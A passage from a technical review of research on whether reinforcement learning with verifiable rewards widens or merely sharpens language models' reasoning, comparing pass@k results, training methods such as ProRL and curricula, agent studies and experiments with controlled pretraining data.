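Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the written reasoning, or chain of thought, is also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL-trained version of it, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge the reasoning behind each answer three times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model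 showed no improvement on Minerva.

Flawed reasoning can earn credit. In one of their examples, a geometry problem, the base model mistook a rhombus for a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still got the correct answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues also explain why RL could improve reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 80% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and that the model reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts. The average reward is 0.24. Correct reasoning earns 0.56 more than average and flawed reasoning 0.14 less, so training makes correct reasoning more common. This argument fits the reweighting view, since it concerns reasoning that the model already produces. The lasting gap on AIME is better evidence that RL creates new behaviors, but it comes from one pair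 of models and depends on the judge being reliable.

The reliability of the judge that Wen and colleagues used is doubtful. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) damaged the reasoning in 720 correct solutions but kept the right final answers. The judge accepted 90% of the intact solutions and 92% of those with an altered number in the middle. Two larger judges also accepted both kinds at nearly equal rates. A judge might miss these small errors but still notice that a rhombus is not a square. Even so, solutions counted by CoT-Pass@K may contain incorrect reasoning. The metric also matters less for newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues found that it was on average 19.7 points below ordinary pass@k for Qwen2.5 models, but only 4.1 points below for current models.

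Yue and colleagues had anticipated lucky guesses and read some solutions by hand. They checked the grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, which came to 25 problems per model. The base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23. On AIME24, they first removed 12 problems that seemed guessable because a model sometimes answered them correctly without writing out any reasoning. The curves on the remaining 18 changed little. Among the hardest of these, Yue and colleagues could clearly judge six problems for each model. The base model had sound reasoning for five and the trained model for four. These checks suggest that lucky guesses don't explain the GSM8K results, but they cover too few AIME problems to rule out the gap that Wen and colleagues found.

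Programming is a cleaner test, and the curves crossed there too. When Wu and colleagues sampled the 7B version of AceReason-Nemotron 2,048 times per problem on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, it solved 83 of 131 problems, while its starting model solved 84. Wen and colleagues note that AceReason-Nemotron's developers had reported a lasting advantage for RL on the same benchmark.

The reversal can also appear at values of k where lucky guesses matter little. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on 500 competition problems. The trained model scored higher than the base model at four attempts but lower at eight, where it scored 86.6% and the base model 88.2%. Lucky guesses probably inflate base models' AIME scores at very large k, but they don't explain the reversal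 as a whole.

### How many attempts should count

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32, arguing that much larger values reward repeated guessing and make models harder to tell apart. But a small k can miss many of the problems a model can solve. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-4B solved 10% of 120 AIME problems with one attempt per problem, 53% with 128 and 62% with 256. The score was still rising at 256, so these results don't suggest a natural upper limit for k.

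The choice of k can determine whether RL counts as creating a new ability. On a set of dice problems, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL solved every problem within 32 attempts, while its starting model solved 48% of them within 1,024 attempts and all of them within 8,192. By the budget-based definition, RL created the ability to solve about half of these problems if the budget is 1,024 attempts, but created no new ability if it is 8,192.

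Whether one success in 1,000 attempts counts as an ability depends on what the model is for. A programmer with good unit tests could run all 1,000 and keep the one that passes, but a person who can't check the answers would have no way to find the correct one.

Taşaltı and colleagues mention critics who would add a reliability threshold, so that a problem counts as solved only if the model succeeds often enough. In the ten-problem example above, the trained model solves seven problems at a threshold of either 50% or 1%, while the base model solves none at 50% and all ten at 1%. The comparison therefore still depends on a choice, which the threshold makes explicit. Very low thresholds also take many samples to test. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

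Using the same temperature for both models could also bias the comparison. RL often makes a model's token choices more predictable, which may put the trained model at a disadvantage when variety matters. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. The trained model's scores at large k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

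A result from Wu and colleagues may help explain why this did so little. They found that ProRL's individual token choices were more uncertain on average after RL, but its final answers were more concentrated. More randomness in token choices can change the wording or the order of the steps without bringing back an answer that the model no longer reaches.

### New solutions and a falling average

A falling pass@k doesn't show that RL taught the model nothing new, because losses can outweigh gains. Chen and colleagues argue that standard RLVR tends to lower pass@256 whether or not it also teaches new skills. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its success rate is probably near one in eight, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's answers. In their main experiment, most of the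 useful learning happened in the first five passes through the training problems. On two hard benchmarks, the next 15 passes raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in training, the model began to solve some of these, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. A single new success is weak evidence of a new ability. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if the success rate had not changed, one success in the two batches of 256 combined would have a 50% chance of falling in the second. The chance that all the successes fall in the second batch is about 3% for five successes and below 1% for seven.

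In another experiment, they trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. The rewards in such a group give standard GRPO no training signal, but their version penalized every wrong answer, which shifts probability toward answers other than those just sampled. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. However, the base model could probably have solved many of these training problems with more attempts. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts still has an 87% chance of failing eight times in a row.

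Chen and colleagues used this idea to build a training method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. On three benchmarks, the trained model's pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's, while standard GRPO and similar methods generally fell below it. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems solved to 19. The method therefore mostly prevented losses in pass@256, with some sign of new solutions on the hardest test.

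*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that losses can be reduced. They were concentrated on problems the base model rarely solved, where the rollouts often contained no correct answer. Keeping the trained model close to the base model on those problems, while training normally on the rest, preserved the rare solutions. Together, these results suggest that much of the narrowing comes from how developers usually run RLVR and could be avoided while still rewarding correct answers.

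Several other comparisons from 2026 are too small to settle much. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that RL does not expand what a model can do. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) shows how averaging can affect the result. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had lost 6.3% of problems and gained 5.4%, averaged over five benchmarks. The average weights each benchmark equally, although four have only 30 or 40 problems and the fifth has 500. The percentages convert to 13 problems lost and 17 gained, which means RL slightly widened the set of problems the model could solve. These counts are too small to show a clear trend, but they illustrate why papers should report the number of problems alongside the percentages.

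Results from much larger models and from other kinds of task also differ from the original pattern. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes applying RL directly to a trillion-parameter base model. Pass@1,024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper interprets this as expansion followed by sharpening. The early rise could partly reflect better formatting, since base models often give answers in a form that a checker can't read. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the gains from short RLVR runs to better formatting. Still, pass@1,024 showed no steady decline like the one Yue and colleagues saw in a much smaller model.

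*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in one category of tasks that require tools. The base model led the RL-trained model by 36% to 34% on the first attempt, but the trained model led by 81% to 77% at 64 attempts. RL had widened the range of tasks the agent could solve without making it more reliable on a single attempt. A 4-point gap in one category is modest evidence, but Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might let RL go further than it does on single-answer problems. Tools give the model new information, which may lead it to solutions it would rarely find alone.

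### Reinforcement learning and distillation

A network of the same size can learn to score higher than the base model at large k. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an RL-trained version and a distilled version, which was trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a stronger model. The distilled model stayed well above the base model at every k, whereas the RL-trained model fell below it at large k.

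Wu and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison by training the same Qwen model on the same math problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On the Minerva benchmark, the RL-trained model solved 41% of problems on the first attempt and the fine-tuned model solved 36%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 67%, the starting model 63% and the RL-trained model 55%. The fine-tuned model solved 28 problems that the starting model hadn't and failed 18 that it had, while the RL-trained model solved 12 new problems and failed 34. Fine-tuning didn't reduce the number of solvable problems on any of the six benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four.

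Fine-tuning and RL give the model different information, even when they use the same problems. Fine-tuning can show the model steps it would almost never have taken, whereas RL only scores what the model writes itself.

Distillation also doesn't show where the new solutions first came from, because DeepSeek R1 was trained with large-scale RL. If that RL mainly made existing solutions more frequent, the smaller model inherited what R1's much larger base model had learned in pretraining. If the RL created new ways of solving problems, some of what the smaller model gained through distillation originally came from RL.

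## Longer, staged and curriculum training on problems the base model fails

Several groups have tried to make RL widen the range of problems a model can solve, as distillation does, by training for longer, rewarding partly correct answers or choosing the order of training problems. Yue and colleagues had left open whether models trained with larger RL runs would overtake the base model at large k.

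GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every rollout in a group fails, and all of these methods have to overcome this problem. They can amplify rare successes that the starting model already produces, or add information from other sources, such as partial credit, related problems or a teacher's solutions.

### Prolonged training

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) and used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. They reported many tasks on which the starting model never produced a correct answer, no matter how many times they sampled it, while the trained model reached 100%.

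ProRL started from a small Qwen model that had already been trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, describe the recipe as GRPO with several additions that keep the model exploring during a long run. One addition skips prompts whose rollouts all earned the same reward. Another sets separate limits on how far a single update can raise or lower a token's probability. ProRL also uses a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, but it periodically resets that reference model.

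Resetting the reference model loosens the limit that a KL penalty places on the ideal solution. With β = 0.2, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 148. If the trained model becomes the new reference, another round of training can multiply the odds by 148 again. A success rate of one in a million would rise to 0.015% in the first round, 2.2% in the second and 77% in the third. This calculation assumes that training reaches the ideal solution in every round, which is unrealistic when successes are so rare.

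Wu and colleagues tested ProRL on puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection, focusing on those that ProRL's developers had highlighted as hard for the starting model. At the largest number of attempts, the starting model solved at least a third of the problems in each of the 15 kinds of puzzle they charted. Both models reached 100% on nine kinds, while ProRL stayed ahead on three and fell behind on the other three. The table shows five examples.

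| Puzzle | First attempt, before and after RL | Most attempts tested | Score at that number, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring a 20-vertex graph | 0% → 88% | 4,096 | 90% → 100% |
| Patterns in rows of digits | 1% → 4% | 2,048 | 57% → 68% |
| Making palindromes | 15% → 92% | 1,024 | 100% → 100% |
| Family relationships | 14% → 84% | 1,024 | 100% → 88% |
| Power functions | 47% → 62% | 1,024 | 100% → 90% |

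As with the dice problems, how much new ability RL appears to have created on the 20-vertex graph problems depends on how many attempts the starting model gets. It solved 29% of them with 256 attempts and 90% with 4,096, while the ProRL model solved all of them within eight.

The format errors that Wu and colleagues corrected probably explain some of the original zeros too. Asked for the prime factors of 561, the starting model might write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the checker accepted only the right-hand side. It also put spaces between the letters of palindromes. ProRL had an advantage with these formats because it had trained on Reasoning Gym data. The corrected scores are not directly comparable with ProRL's original ones. Learning a format does change a model's behavior, but much less than learning to solve the puzzle.

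Format is a less convincing explanation for boxnet, one of the puzzles on which ProRL kept its lead, because models have also improved on it after RL in a different subject. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), RL on mathematics raised a Qwen3 model's pass@1,024 on boxnet from 34% to 51%. A Gemma 3 model trained on mathematics also improved at 1,024 attempts, even though its first-attempt accuracy fell. RL on mathematics could still have made the models better at following instructions in general. More often, the paper finds that RL raises pass@1 and lowers pass@1,024, especially in mathematics. Boxnet may be an exception because the starting models so rarely solve it, which leaves more room for gains and fewer rare solutions to lose.

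Training for longer does not widen coverage by itself. Wu and colleagues ran DAPO for 300 steps from the same starting model as ProRL and tracked its pass@256. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, the score fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Compared with the starting model, the trained model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 at step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On two other benchmarks, its score rose above the starting score by one problem partway through training but finished below it. ProRL's other components probably protect it from a steeper decline, but Wu and colleagues compared complete training recipes and did not test those components separately.

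They also found signs that ProRL moved away from solutions it had not discovered. They measured how well the models before and after RL predicted solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model. On AIME24 problems that neither model solved, RL made these solutions less likely, raising their perplexity from 8.8 to 14.9. On the few OlympiadBench problems that only ProRL solved, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38. This fits the spillover account, in which training on solved problems can suppress correct answers to unsolved ones.

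The starting model may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that RL often does no more than sharpen a model because earlier fine-tuning has already trained it on correct solutions to the same questions. In its experiments, RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. However, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal narrowing. Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics tests, and the base models still outperformed the RL-trained ones at large k, so supervised fine-tuning can't be the only cause of narrowing.

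### A long flat phase and a sudden rise

A cleaner test uses problems that are unlikely to appear in a model's pretraining data. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such problems from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of colored tape. Some factory components remove the color at the front of the tape and route the robot according to that color, and others add a color at the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text-based programming language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither the language nor the solutions could have appeared in the pretraining data.

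The main experiment used 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles from a family called HAS, in which the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Standard GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test case, made no progress.

Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages:

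1. They first rewarded each program for the *fraction* of test cases it passed. This gave the model something to learn from even when no program was fully correct. The reward leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test.
2. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps the full-pass rate stayed below 1%. It then rose abruptly, and the final model solved all of the test puzzles.

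They call the abrupt rise "grokking", a term for when a network suddenly generalizes long after it seems to have stopped improving. They interpret this as the model exploring during the flat phase and then discovering the key strategy.

The success rate can rise steadily while its curve looks flat, though. Each training step generated 768 programs, 16 for each of 48 puzzles. Even at a full-pass rate of 0.1%, training would produce about three correct programs every four steps, and GRPO gives a lone success in a group a large weight. If training multiplied the odds of success by the same factor at each step, the rate would take about as long to climb from 0.01% to 1% as from 1% to 50%. On a linear scale, the first climb would be barely visible, so the second would look like a breakthrough. The sudden rise could therefore reflect either the gradual amplification of a rare success or a sudden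 discovery.

The partial reward probably supplied some of the missing information. A sample answer from the starting model outlined the right general approach, tracking how much of the sequence had appeared, but its program had two kinds of mistake. It left out the keywords that declare each component, and its logic was wrong because it rejected a robot at the first color that didn't fit instead of continuing to look for the sequence. A reward for passing some of the tests can favor programs with valid syntax long before any of them has correct logic.

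Learning the syntax was not enough to solve HAS, however. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the partial reward with a curriculum. The model practiced first on three basic families of Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. One intermediate family involved matching patterns in the tape, and the other involved reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. The two were about equally difficult, and both let the model practice the new language. The model solved nearly all of the HAS puzzles after training on the pattern puzzles, but its score stayed low after training on the number puzzles. It must therefore have learned something about finding patterns from the pattern puzzles that it did not learn from the number puzzles.

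By the budget-based definition, RL created a new ability here, but 128 attempts is a small budget compared with those Wu and colleagues used. If none of the 12,800 test programs was correct, the average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. A model with a rate just under that limit would still solve a puzzle 85% of the time if given 8,192 attempts. The result does show that RL can bring a 4-billion-parameter model to nearly perfect performance from a success rate too low for standard GRPO to use, without anyone showing it a correct program.

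The method failed on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the factory must put a given sequence at the beginning of the tape although its components can add colors only at the end. The partial reward rose a little and leveled off, and no program passed every test. Partial credit helps only if improving on the tests leads toward a full solution, and a program can earn credit without getting closer to one.

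Sun and colleagues tried two ways to shorten the flat phase, and both made the rise come sooner. But reusing earlier correct programs slowed the final improvement, and showing the model its failed test cases made training less stable.

A separate experiment tested how far newly learned skills transfer. The same 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. The all-or-nothing reward was enough because the model already solved these problems occasionally, and accuracy on the training problems jumped to about 70% around step 200. The trained model passed 70–85% of new problems at the training difficulty, 50–75% at the next level and less than 10% two levels above that. It also handled some untrained combinations of skills. It stayed near zero on problems whose special starting conditions produce perfectly periodic motion, which call for a different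 kind of solution from the simulator RL had taught it to write.

### A curriculum with a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader gain on ordinary mathematics problems. The method sorts training problems by how many attempts the current model needs to solve them. Problems that take 33 to 256 attempts form the "Frontier" group, and those still unsolved after 256 form the "Beyond" group.

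In each round of the curriculum, the researchers first sample the model to sort the problems. They then fine-tune it on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model wrote for Frontier and Beyond problems. Finally, they run GRPO on hard problems mixed with enough solvable ones to provide a signal. As the model improves, some Beyond problems become solvable and can contribute to the next round. The researchers ran three rounds on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

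Across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 500 competition problems in MATH500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The two methods differed most for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, where pass@256 was 73.6% before training, 55.4% after standard RLVR and 88.0% after the curriculum.

Cai and colleagues also counted individual problems. Summed over the five models, 538 problems were unsolved before training, and the curriculum made 226 of them solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, which implies that the models became unable to solve about 38 problems they could solve before. Gains outnumbered losses by about six to one, whereas Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in every model they compared.

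This result can't be attributed to RL alone, because each model also learned from 60 to 103 teacher solutions over the three rounds. That is very little data for distillation, but the solutions were for exactly the problems where RL had nothing to reinforce. The experiment didn't test the teacher's solutions without RL, so it can't show how much each contributed. Plausibly, the teacher provided the first examples of useful methods and RL made them more frequent.

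The starting scores also raise doubts. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from a 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, solved only 15% of MATH500 problems on the first attempt. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a distilled model less than a fifth of its size averaged 85% on the same benchmark, with answers thousands of tokens long. Most likely, the larger model reached its output limit before it finished, or the checker couldn't read its answers. The teacher's solutions always put the final answer in a standard box, so the curriculum may have taught the models to finish and format their answers as well as to reason. Standard RLVR can also fix such problems, which may be why it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

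The reported scores are not fully consistent either. After the curriculum, Qwen2.5-7B's first-attempt score on MATH500 is 63.9% in the main results but 46.1% in the detailed ones. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the count of 86 unsolved problems before training doesn't match the 53 implied by the pass@256 scores. These discrepancies are probably too small to cancel out the overall improvement, but they make the exact ratio of gains to losses uncertain.

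### Agents that act over many turns

An agent that uses tools is limited by the number of turns in each attempt as well as the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* illustrates this with a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent must first search for the director's name and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, even a thousand attempts won't produce the answer, unless the model learned it in training.

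The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions and allowed up to five searches in each attempt. On 100 test questions that needed two dependent searches, the RL-trained agent took the lead at 64 attempts by gaining five questions and losing one. It also gained five and lost one on 100 questions where the two searches were independent. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the combined 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems without tools, which were not part of the training, the agent gained three and lost three.

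The paper calls this an expansion of what the agent can do, but explains it as reweighting. Both the starting agent and the trained one stopped benefiting from extra searches after about two, so RL did not teach longer chains of searches. The trained agent mainly got better at turning the pages it found into correct answers, using strategies the starting agent already had. The two descriptions are compatible, because making each part of an existing strategy more reliable can let the agent answer questions that it previously couldn't answer within the sampling budget.

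Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions had the opposite effect on the two-step questions: the agent gained three and lost seven. It also tried only about 15 combinations of searches per question, compared with 40 for the starting agent and 46 for the RL-trained one. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning preserved or widened coverage in mathematics, but their data covered many more problems, while the search agent learned from a small set of demonstrations that researchers had assembled from annotations. Fine-tuning can therefore widen or narrow a model's abilities, depending on the demonstrations used.

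In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on four tasks with longer interactions: crossing a grid with hazards (FrozenLake), revising code (DeepCoder-MT), calling software functions (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL). Unlike most models in the single-answer comparisons, the trained models stayed ahead of the starting models as the number of attempts grew. But their lead depended on the number of turns, as these results for the 4-billion-parameter model with eight attempts show.

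| Task and full turn limit | Quarter of the turns, before and after GRPO | All turns, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 turns | 30.3% → 28.7% | 61.6% → 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 turns | 34.0% → 29.2% | 48.3% → 59.0% |
| BFCL, 24 turns | 3.0% → 2.5% | 26.4% → 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 turns | 23.1% → 23.1% | 33.5% → 46.0% |

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same intermediate situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose better actions in only 47% of the coding situations and 43% of the grid situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, these figures rose to 67% and 66%. After such a mistake, the trained model completed 38.5% of the coding tasks and the starting model completed 22.9%. On the grid, the figures were 51.3% and 38.6%.

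The gains therefore came largely from recovering after errors, which takes extra turns. Small improvements at each step multiply over a long task, but a model can also complete many more long tasks without making fewer mistakes if it recovers from more of them.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the starting model could have produced the trained model's behavior. On command-line tasks, the starting model assigned the trained model's individual actions almost the same probability as its own. But by the end of training, the trained model assigned its whole successful attempts a probability about e^228, or 10^99, times as high as the starting model did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is how RL can go beyond the starting model's pass@k without improving every action. The ratio exaggerates the difference in ability, though, because it covers every word of the agent's reasoning, and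 the starting model might solve the same task in different words.

The weakness with few turns seems to come from the training method. Standard training allowed the full number of turns on every task and gave slow and quick successes the same reward. When Zhu and colleagues varied the limit during training and told the model how many turns remained, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on FrozenLake with a quarter of the turns rose from 28.7% to 37.6%. Its score with all 70 turns was 73.5%, about the same as with standard training.

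## Experiments in which the pretraining data is known

When a public model solves a new kind of problem after RL, nobody outside the company that built it can be sure what it had already learned in pretraining. Most of the comparisons so far used models from the Qwen family, and *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) points out that Qwen's developer has not disclosed the synthetic math and code in its pretraining data. Repeated sampling can't reveal what the pretraining data contained, because a model that fails a problem 1,000 times may never have been trained on the right method, or may have been trained on many examples of it and still rarely use it.

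Researchers can pretrain a small model from scratch on data they choose, as Shen and colleagues did with chess. Alternatively, they can invent a task that is very unlikely to appear in a public model's pretraining data, teach the model the basic skills through fine-tuning, and then run RL. Invented tasks let researchers use larger models, but they can't tell whether pretraining taught something general that helps, such as how to follow nested instructions.

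### Competing formats in a known mixture

Zhao and colleagues pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents mixed with worked solutions from three public datasets. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in two different styles of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary prose. During RL on grade-school math problems, the researchers could therefore tell from an answer's format which dataset it resembled.

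A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the RL problems. Its accuracy also rose fastest then, but its pass@64 fell slightly toward the end of training. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model kept some prose answers and reached about the same first-attempt accuracy, and its pass@64 stayed steady.

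Models usually settled on the format that was most accurate before RL, but not always. One model saw TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times in pretraining. It began RL with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the more accurate TinyGSM format, and ended up using the TinyGSM format. Another model saw OpenMathInstruct1 eight times. It started with similar shares, and its TinyGSM answers were also more accurate, but it ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 format and finished with lower accuracy.

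Model size also affected the result. Given the same three datasets, the 1-billion-parameter model came to favor prose. So even when RL only amplifies a behavior from pretraining, knowing the pretraining data may not be enough to predict which behavior it will amplify.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found in *Select and Improve* that RL can teach a model to match its method to the problem instead of settling on a single way of answering. They used arithmetic that wraps around at 11, on 11 elements with scrambled names. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a series of steps to a known element, a task suited to working forward. In an inversion problem, it gets the final result and has to recover the starting element, a task suited to undoing the steps from the end.

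The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with two to five steps, showing it forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture. They then ran GRPO on problems with six to nine steps. The table gives first-attempt accuracy on these longer problems.

| Solutions shown before RL | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
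| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Before RL, the model trained on both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of RL, it was working forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems. The other two models, each trained on only one method, never developed the other. The backward-only model improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion but stayed at about 12% on evaluation.

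The results probably differ from those in *Echo Chamber* because the problems differ. Grade-school word problems are similar enough that one format works for all of them, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues built a task in which neither method works well on every problem. The difficulty of the RL problems also mattered. When the researchers ran RL on problems with two to five steps, the models that knew only one method got slightly worse at the longer ones.

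### Combining two skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. They wrote 25 functions with meaningless names, each of which transforms a string. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighboring letters, and func_15 puts marks around every letter. The model had to predict a function's output without running any code.

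Training had two stages. The first was rejection fine-tuning, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote out predictions with each function's definition in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct predictions, removed the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to recall each function from its name. In the second stage, they ran GRPO on problems such as func_15(func_16(x)), with a reward only for the correct final string. The tests used functions that were not used in RL.

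RL on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on nested pairs and near zero on anything deeper. RL on pairs raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four. After RL on pairs, accuracy was 64% on pairs, and each additional function roughly halved it.

Supervised training on the same pairs worked much worse. Repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning reached 15% on pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on three functions. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the mistakes on three-function problems. After rejection fine-tuning or RL on single functions, the trained model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers. After RL on pairs, it no longer did so, and most of its failures were errors in applying a single function.

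The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues first taught a model the basics of both the string problems and Countdown, then ran RL on the string problems alone. Accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles rose from about 17% to 35%. A model that had the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

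Yuan and colleagues also compared the starting model with the RL-trained model over many attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as attempts increased. On five-function problems, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. They take the widening gap as clear evidence of a new skill, but a gap can also widen when one model is only more reliable than the other. For example, if one model solves each problem 0.1% of the time and another 0.01%, their scores are nearly equal at one attempt, 64% and 10% at 1,024, and almost 100% for both at 100,000. RL did make some five-function problems solvable within 1,024 attempts, but the curves can't show that the starting model lacked the skill altogether.

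Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, raise the related objection that Llama may have learned to compose functions in pretraining. Nested function calls are very common in code. The invented names hide what each function does but not what the parentheses mean, so RL may have taught the model to apply a familiar pattern to unfamiliar functions.

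### Why two composition experiments disagree

Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result when they chained evaluation and inversion problems together, so that the answer to one part became an input to the next. They fine-tuned one model on separate problems and another on the same kinds of problem plus some two-part chains. They then trained both with RL on chains of three to five parts. The model fine-tuned on two-part chains improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, even though it could solve the individual parts. They conclude that RL doesn't teach composition from scratch and acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

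The most likely explanation is the difficulty of the RL problems. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs of functions, the easiest possible compositions. Their starting model already solved about 5% of three-function problems and presumably more of the pairs, so RL had successes to reinforce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began RL with chains of at least three parts, which a model that has never seen a chain may almost never solve properly.

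Such a model would still earn some rewards, because it would guess the right element one time in 11. Slightly more than half of all groups of eight would contain at least one correct guess. GRPO would reinforce the reasoning that came before that guess, even though the reasoning is mostly noise.

The fine-tuning may also have contributed to the difference. Yuan and colleagues used solutions that the model had written itself, which probably left its usual ways of reasoning intact. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained theirs for 20 passes over 2,048 solutions in a fixed template. A model trained so heavily on one template may have trouble writing anything else, including a chain of two solutions. Their model was also less than a fifth the size of Yuan's. Differences between base models alone can reverse the result, as in Qu's string-editing experiment.

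To help separate these explanations, one could take the model that had seen only separate problems and train it with RL on two-part chains. If it learned to compose, the obstacle was the difficulty of the earlier RL problems. If it didn't, the cause would more likely be the fine-tuning or the base model.

### Practicing parts or whole tasks

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared RL on single operations with RL on sequences of them. The tasks involve data structures such as arrays. A single-operation problem might ask for the result of inserting a 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3]. A composed problem might require an insertion, a deletion and another insertion, with the reward based only on the final array.

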